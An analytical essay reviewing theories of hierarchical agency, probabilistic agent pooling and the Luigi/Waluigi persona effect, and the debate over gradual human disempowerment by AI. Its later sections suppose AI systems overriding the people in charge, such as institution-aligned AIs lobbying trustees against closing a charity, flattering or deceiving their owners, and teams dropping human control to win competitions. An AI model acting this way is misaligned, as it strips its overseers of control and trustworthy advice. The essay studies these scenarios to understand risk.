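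Gillen thinks active inference is expected utility in another notation, and also worries that a theory built on internal conflict will not give stable goals. If an AI's conduct depends on a balance between drives, a shift in the balance can change what the AI pursues, and a developer who approved of the old balance can't be sure the new one is acceptable. Kulveit could answer that people's values do change and that he wants to specify which changes are fair. That would make instability part of his subject, but the developer would still have no assurance about the new balance.

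### A test for collective intent

A review of Kulveit's post, very probably by Vanessa Kosoy, contains a sketch that is precise enough to test. The reviewer was not fully convinced by the hierarchical frame but agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent. A good answer might even let alignment researchers treat a divided person as one agent without worrying about the divisions.

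The test is whether some combination of beliefs and utilities would make a choice uniquely best. The beliefs may be about how the rest of the world responds to the choice, and for a group, that includes what everyone outside it decides.

In the coin-flipping example, Ann and Ben can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Ann's toss shows intent, because she might want the coins to match and believe that Ben will foresee any fixed choice and show the opposite face. Heads and tails are then worth 0 to her, and tossing is worth ½. Ben's toss makes sense in the same way if he wants the coins to differ. For the pair, however, two tosses give each of the four possible results a probability of ¼, so their value is the average of the four utilities. That average is never higher than the highest of the four, which the pair could get by choosing both faces, so tossing is never uniquely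 best for the pair.

In a separate note about systems that influence the world, Kosoy explains the reasoning behind this kind of test: a system that could force one outcome or another but settles for a mixture "leaves something to chance". The test also gives a sensible result when the pair has an opponent. Suppose a burglar can foresee any fixed choice, and Ann and Ben win unless he guesses both faces correctly. They win three times in four if both toss, and at most half the time otherwise, so two tosses now show collective intent.

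When choices are fixed, the test can attribute collective intent to strangers. In the case with no burglar, Ann might show heads in Prague while Ben, who has never heard of her, shows tails in Lima. A utility function that gives the pair 1 for this exact result and 0 for any other makes their choices uniquely best, so the pair has collective intent under the test. The same is true of any two fixed choices by any two strangers. The test detects whether someone could have intended the joint result, which is a much weaker condition than the existence of a group that did.

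In her note, Kosoy recognises a similar problem with agents that act over time, where a contrived utility function can justify any course of action. To address it, she considers counting only influence over things beyond the system's own outputs. In the coin example, the outcome could be a lamp that lights when both coins show heads. Heads in Prague and tails in Lima would no longer count as intended, because other choices also leave the lamp dark. But two strangers who both happen to show heads would still pass. A stricter test would probably need Kulveit's idea that ascribing a goal to a system should shorten the description of what it does. A goal invented afterwards to fit a single result would not do this. The reviewer thought that a full theory of groups would first need a theory of single agents.

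### Agents as probability distributions

The most developed mathematics so far comes from Ngo's side. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution P_i over a finite set of outcomes. As in active inference, giving an outcome a high probability counts as favouring it. They define the agent's welfare from an outcome o as log P_i(o), and justify this by noting that language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text.

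To combine agents, they use logarithmic pooling. One raises each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A member gains from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the pooled distribution P than under its own. The difference is the welfare gap:

Δ_i = E_P[log P_i] − E_{P_i}[log P_i] = H(P_i) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ P_i)

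H measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL, which is never negative, measures how far P is from P_i. A member can therefore gain only if the whole's distribution, P, is less spread out than the member's own, P_i.

With two outcomes, the members can never all gain. Suppose one agent gives outcome A a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.8. With equal weights, the pool gives A about 0.71. The welfare gaps are

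Δ₁ = (0.71 − 0.6) × ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ +0.045

Δ₂ = (0.71 − 0.8) × ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ −0.125

Changing the weights shifts the pooled value but keeps it between 0.6 and 0.8, so the agent that favours the outcome more strongly always loses. If the two agents favour different outcomes, both lose.

This is less discouraging than it looks, because the welfare gap compares the coalition with a world in which the agent's own distribution comes true, which is roughly a world where the agent gets its way. Few people who join a firm or a trade union have that alternative. If the two agents would otherwise face an even chance of A, the same pool leaves them better off by about 0.09 and 0.29.

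With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain even by the stricter standard. For example, two flatmates are choosing dinner. Both like pizza best, but their second choices differ, and neither much likes the other's. The linear pool in the table is the simple average of their distributions.

| | First flatmate | Second flatmate | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 80% | 80% | 90.2% | 80% |
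| Curry | 19% | 1% | 4.9% | 10% |
| Salad | 1% | 19% | 4.9% | 10% |

Each flatmate gains about 0.03 under the logarithmic pool and loses about 0.26 under the linear pool. The logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities, so an option that either flatmate dislikes loses most of its weight to their shared favourite.

Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make some members better off without making others worse off, whatever the number of outcomes. The formula for the welfare gap shows why. Linear pooling averages the members' distributions, and the result is at least as spread out as those distributions are on average. But a member gains only if the result is less spread out than its own distribution. Linear pooling amounts to choosing a dictator by lot, which bears on another of Wyeth's objections. He argued that a coalition is unstable because its members might choose a leader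 at random, turning it into an ordinary maximiser. Ngo replied that this would be very inefficient, and in the flatmates' case it is clearly the worse arrangement for both.

### From one level to the next

A pool of distributions is itself a distribution, so it can join a larger pool. Replacing a member with subagents that pool to the same distribution, and dividing its weight among them, leaves the larger pool unchanged. But a member can gain from joining while one of its subagents loses. The mathematics can therefore express cases such as a merger that benefits a department but harms some of its staff. This comes close to what Kulveit wanted from a definition of kindness, since one could call a pool kind if no subagent at any level has a negative welfare gap.

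Some of the other results hold too easily. Any agent in the model can be split into any number of distinct subagents. A chess engine that gives every legal move some probability would therefore have as many subagents as anyone wanted to find, which is close to Wyeth's complaint about infinite divisibility. Requiring every subagent to gain rules out many of these decompositions. For instance, slightly altered copies of the parent cannot all gain, and for some sets of agents, no choice of weights would benefit every member.

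Lee and colleagues also show that if an agent has a decomposition in which every subagent strictly gains, then so does every agent close enough to it. This only slightly eases Gillen's concern. A small change need not break up the coalition, but it does alter the agent's goals slightly, and a long series of small changes could alter them by any amount.

### Luigi and Waluigi

The paper applies this framework to an effect that language model users have noticed. Once a model has been trained to have a desirable trait, such as helpfulness, it can become easier to draw out the opposite trait, often through role-play. The desirable persona is usually called Luigi and its opposite Waluigi, after the Nintendo characters.

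Lee and colleagues treat the model as a logarithmic pool of personas. Raising Luigi's weight by δ moves the model's log-probabilities in the direction Luigi prefers. Suppose, though, that the model's behaviour as a whole may change by at most ε, as when developers penalise fine-tuning for straying too far from the original model. If δ is large enough compared with ε, something has to push the other way. Let s be the strength of Luigi's preferences and c the strength of Waluigi's opposition to them. If the only other persona is neutral between the two, then, for small changes, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least

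(δs² − εs) / c

With s = 1, δ = 0.1, ε = 0.04 and c = 0.5, that is a rise of 0.12, and the neutral persona loses 0.22, which offsets both increases.

The general theorem does not show that Waluigi must gain weight, because the model can also compensate by giving less weight to personas that agree with Luigi. The paper tries to rule this out with a special case in which Waluigi alone opposes Luigi and no other persona loses weight. But the changes in weight must sum to zero, so if Luigi gains and none of the others lose, Waluigi must lose weight, not gain it as the paper concludes. The remaining result is sound but modest. If one pushes a model in some direction and it barely moves, something is offsetting the push. This result does not depend on the personas being agents.

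A further theorem shows that, to a first approximation, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing him reduces the likelihood of bad outputs more than strengthening Luigi alone, given the same limit on how far the model may change. This would be useful to developers if it held for real models. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline, and caution that their personas are heuristic names for components that need not be identifiable in a trained network.

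### Measured against Kulveit's requirements

The paper meets Kulveit's requirement that wholes and parts be the same type of object. Unlike most competing proposals, it also has theorems about what happens when one moves between levels.

It only partly meets the requirement to represent intentions. The opening definitions keep an agent's beliefs and welfare separate, but the main results derive welfare from belief, so a farmer who expects and dreads a drought would count as wanting one. Filan raised the same doubt about active inference. The agents also have no actions apart from their distributions, so they cannot bluff or bargain.

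The paper does worst on expressiveness. It can represent a conflict between levels, but only at a single moment and with the members' wishes taken as given, so it can't represent a company trying to make its employees more loyal. It also doesn't resolve the puzzle of the cult, because a convert whose distribution has come to match the cult's has a welfare gap of exactly zero. Her conversion would count as a loss only if her welfare were measured by the distribution she had before she joined, and the theory gives no reason to prefer that one.

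## Whether treating institutions as agents strengthens the case for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit already uses the idea of superagents to argue for gradual disempowerment, though the theory behind it is unfinished. Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that humans could lose control of the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. He thinks that states and companies have interests of their own, and that their AIs would serve those interests even if every person also had a loyal AI. His critics reply that people run these institutions and would not give up control of them.

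### The argument of the paper

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think today's institutions are fairly well aligned in this sense because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions can't function without people. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and she can afford it mainly because someone pays for her work too. Workers have received around 60% of US GDP for over a century.

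AI could remove the need for people. A company that insists on close human oversight would lose ground to a rival that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments. As wages disappear, people have less to spend, and strikes no longer threaten anyone. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, called liberal democracy an "aberration" in history. He argued that it arose when a country could keep up with its rivals only if its people had schooling and freedom. Even the cruellest governments of the past depended on people, which limited how badly they could treat them, and that limit would also disappear if governments no longer needed people.

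Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money to change laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy, and a worse one in which AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

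None of these steps requires an institution to be an agent. A market can stop producing food for people who have no money, whether or not it has goals. A later article, *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, restates the thesis in the same way, describing systems that come to rely less on people and drift away from human interests.

The premise about agents became prominent when Kulveit defended the paper in forum comments. Restating one of its claims, he said roughly that individuals build and deploy few AIs, and that most come from companies, governments and other structures that tend to preserve themselves. He argued that these structures are much less aligned to humans than they seem, so AIs aligned to them would probably disempower people. Critics dispute whether a company's interests differ from those of the people in charge, though hardly anyone denies that they can differ from those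 of its customers or cleaners.

### A personal AI for everyone

Kulveit used this premise to argue against a popular remedy, giving everyone an AI that represents them faithfully. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, he supposes, for illustration, that individual humans hold 60% of the agency in the world, companies 20% and states 20%. If individuals get AI representatives, companies and states will presumably get them too, and a representative becomes more capable when its owner spends more on computing power.

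Suppose personal AIs double what individuals can do, while the AIs of companies and states multiply what those institutions can do by six. The 60:20:20 split between individuals, companies and states becomes 120:120:120. Individuals' share falls from 60% to 33%, even though they can do twice as much as before.

Rich companies can already hire better lawyers than their opponents, so it isn't obvious why AI would make things worse. Kulveit answers that companies and individuals currently both think with human brains. Someone who sues a large company faces, at worst, the best human lawyers it can find, and can sometimes outwit them. Someone relying on a cheap AI would have much less chance against the most expensive one. Companies also run poorly on brains, because their knowledge and plans have to be spread across many people. AI would remove this limitation, and Kulveit bets that it is "easier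 to upload Google, than to upload you".

Kulveit thinks that limiting companies to AIs no stronger than anyone else's wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a company's AIs can share information and pursue one strategy, while personal AIs serve people who want different things. One commenter replied that personal AIs with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies would not be the only ones with this advantage. Kulveit wants people to have such AIs, but he thinks people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

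The split assumes the disputed premise by counting a company's 20% separately from individuals' 60%. If shareholders control the company, some of its agency is theirs. Whether AI for companies takes power from humans or only moves it from some humans to others depends on how agency divides between a whole and its parts, which a theory of hierarchical agency would have to explain. Kulveit would also like a related theory of what bargains to expect between agents of unequal cognitive power. He says his group tried to study this by having AIs negotiate with each other, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

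### Would the people in charge give up control?

Another commenter under Kulveit's post asked why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their shareholders. Greenblatt had already made the same point in a discussion of the paper, arguing that the problem would not be existential if researchers solved single-single alignment, the alignment of one AI with one human principal. Before changing how an organisation works, its owners and officials would ask their AIs what would happen, and they would do something else if the answer was that humans would lose all power. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power and can vote accordingly. Greenblatt thinks almost all of them would be too savvy to make the "crazily disempowering move" of putting an AI in charge and aligning it to a mission instead of to the people who now control the organisation.

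Greenblatt rejects only the idea that very powerful people, without first asking for advice, would be deluded by the organisations they themselves run. He agrees that aligning every AI to something like the mission of a non-profit would cause trouble. He also expects that some people may seize power by deluding everyone else, and he doesn't think a typical person should find his argument reassuring.

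Kulveit replied that Greenblatt overestimates how much control leaders have even today. A prime minister or chief executive has personal aims but also serves the logic of the institution, often getting power, status and money in exchange for serving "the local god". He thinks this bargain is mostly unconscious. In his account, one part of the leader's mind is loyal to the institution and bargains with the other parts, and the leader sincerely believes in the result. His view of the mind as a composite therefore supports his view of the state. A leader whose wishes have already adapted to the institution may ask an AI for advice and still choose what is good for the institution.

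This describes many leaders reasonably well, but it doesn't show that they would give up their positions. A prime minister who has absorbed the state's interests usually still fights hard to stay in office, and Greenblatt's argument depends only on leaders doing so.

Kulveit also doubted that the advice would be much use. He imagined an AI confirming that its user is on the way to disempowerment and that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then says it can't advise on destabilising the government, because government-aligned overseers are watching it, and offers mental health advice instead. This scenario is plausible for an ordinary citizen but less plausible for the officials the overseers report to, and Greenblatt's argument is mainly about people like those officials.

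A commenter who tried to reconstruct Kulveit's view suggested that advice could also fail because companies may build AIs that are superhuman at profitable tasks but poor at foreseeing slow institutional drift, a skill that is hard to learn from training data. The AIs could then seem perfectly aligned, with their faults appearing only over long periods.

The paper's authors are not entirely confident on this point. Duvenaud has granted that AIs aligned to one person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem themselves. In another exchange, one of the authors said that even fully aligned representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, but was not certain. The outcome would depend on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. For example, AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might compete to be the first to make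 threats they can't take back.

### Davidson's objection and the British Crown

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, made the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the most convincing versions of the thesis depend either on misaligned AI or on power concentrating in a few humans. If AI takes every job, humans still own the capital, and aligned AIs can invest it for them. If AIs earn wages, competition between AIs that are cheap to copy may push those wages down to the AIs' running costs, and governments can tax whatever is left. Most people could still lose their influence while the owners of capital keep theirs.

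Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the people at the top would lose power. He argues that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that if they have solved alignment, they can have truthful, superintelligent assistants warn them of a coming catastrophe. He accepts that all humans could be disempowered even so, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

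Some of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit said that if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need neither misalignment nor a human elite. He agreed that they depend on misalignment if "aligned" means something as strong as carrying out what humanity would want on reflection. Davidson replied that he disagrees even under the weaker definition.

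Kulveit replied that states and large companies aren't controlled by a few dozen people, and that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. For example, the United Kingdom's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still acts in the King's name. It descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. At first the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money himself, but now he can't. Kulveit suggests that AI systems might similarly collect income in the name of humans who have little say in how it is spent.

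A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power smoothly and subtly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and Louis XVI of France was executed. Later British kings peacefully gave up their remaining power, but they knew what had happened to the others. On this reading, the equivalent would be AIs taking some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to the sudden takeover that the paper was meant to offer an alternative to. The commenter did see a better parallel in aristocrats who read Voltaire and came to doubt their own privileges. But Voltaire had few equally witty opponents, whereas people who wanted to defend human control could use AI to produce content about as engaging as the other side's.

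Kulveit used the British Crown to show that formal power can become an empty title, and it does show that. But whether or not the change was violent, the power that kings lost went to other people, first ministers and members of parliament and eventually voters. So the history of the Crown fits Davidson's view, in which power moves between humans, at least as well as it fits Kulveit's.

### Whose AI is it?

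Kulveit's stronger argument is about the AIs that governments will use. If the US government's AIs are aligned to the state, he says, human officials will end up rubber-stamping the AIs' decisions. If they are aligned to the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Aligning the AIs to the state to prevent dictatorship would therefore help to remove power from humans in general.

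Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI aligned to the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. A third option, which would support his case, is a government AI that follows lawful procedures, including the ones by which voters replace officials and legislators change the AI's instructions. People would then control it collectively, though no single person would. Kulveit could reply that such procedures last only while governments have a reason to respect them. That is a serious worry, but it comes from the original argument that governments will stop needing people, and it would be just as serious if the state were not an agent.

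Kulveit's deeper disagreement with Davidson is about where preferences come from. Davidson expects people with money to pay for culture that is good for them. Kulveit objects that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, even though culture largely creates them. Anonymous social media accounts whose owners earn almost nothing can influence what a billionaire thinks. Davidson replied that humans would own the AIs that produce culture. But owning the AIs may not help much if the culture they produce changes the owners' preferences too.

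### An argument that needs only competition

The same conclusion might follow without any superagents. In the discussion with Greenblatt, a defender of the paper, apparently its co-author David Krueger, described two teams of humans and AIs. The humans in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Those in team B ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. Only the team that is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The defender predicted that A would survive, with its humans no longer in power. Neither team has interests separate from those of its members. The humans in A lose control through their own choice, and the competition eliminates those who choose otherwise.

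Greenblatt answered that B need not fall behind. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does, while letting the humans decide what to do with the resources in the end. Keeping those humans alive would take very few resources.

He also worked through a case in which alignment is unsolved. Suppose two companies compete and B's lead is equally likely to be anything from −3 to +3 months. B stops for a month to work on alignment, which has a 50% chance of success, and A does not. B stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, so the chance that B wins with an aligned AI is

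(2/6) × (1/2) = 1/6

B would have had an even chance without the delay and the alignment problem. With them, its prospects are three times worse, but Greenblatt regards this as a one-time loss and more a problem of misaligned AI than of gradual disempowerment.

He identified the crux as whether human control sets B back once or continually. If B loses 10% of its power once and then grows as fast as A, it stays at 90% of A's power. If control makes B lose 1% relative to A every week, B has about 59% of A's power after a year and 7% after five. Krueger, if he was the defender, expects some of these losses to continue even when alignment is solved, because getting good evidence that a particular system is aligned would still take substantial resources. People who skip the checks would move faster each time.

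Another commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on workers. One employs a human and five automated workers, while its rival employs ten automated workers, so investors will prefer the rival. This is a good argument that humans will lose their jobs, but humans could still own the rival. Greenblatt was happy for AIs to make the decisions and thought the important question was "who ultimately gets to spend the profits".

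Davidson also made an argument against his own position, based on competition and self-deception. AI companies could stop selling truthful AIs because those AIs make the companies look bad, and states might prefer AIs that flatter their motives. The companies could then deceive themselves about what they were selling, until even their owners had no adviser to warn them. This argument addresses Greenblatt's main objection without assuming that companies have interests of their own. Davidson found it more convincing than he had expected, but he still didn't think the risk was large. He reasoned that AIs have to be truthful where people can check them, that this truthfulness might carry over to other subjects, and that companies could keep truthful models for internal use.

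### What the superagent premise would predict

Competition explains why institutions might drop human control when rivals threaten them. Conflicts between owners and managers explain why a company might act against its owners, but in those cases some manager usually gains. Unlike either explanation, the superagent premise predicts that an institution with no serious rivals would resist the people in charge even when no human benefits.

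Most familiar examples can't show whether an institution has goals of its own, because the people in it often benefit from the same actions. A chief executive who puts the company's growth first is often increasing her own pay as well. A charity that has eradicated the disease it was founded to fight may look for another disease, but its staff also want to keep their jobs. AI would allow a cleaner test. Suppose AIs that draw no salaries do all of the charity's work, and the trustees vote to close it. If the AIs don't resist, the earlier search for another disease probably came from the staff's wish to keep their jobs. If the AIs lobby the trustees to change their minds, something other than jobs is keeping the charity going.

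Davidson could call that misalignment, since the AIs aren't doing what the trustees want, while Kulveit could say they are aligned to the charity. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, and neither requires the charity to have been an agent before the AIs arrived. Someone could have trained the AIs to pursue the charity's mission without thinking about what should happen once it was complete.

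Treating institutions as agents may be more useful for deciding what to look for than for proving that disempowerment will happen. If Kulveit is right, the important question is whether an institution's AI follows the organisation or its human leaders when their instructions conflict. Kulveit asked Greenblatt whether today's AIs are aligned to individual humans. Kulveit's impression was that they aren't, and that nobody seriously tries to make them so. This impression counts against assuming that single-single alignment will arrive by default, though it doesn't show that leaders would accept an AI that overrules them.
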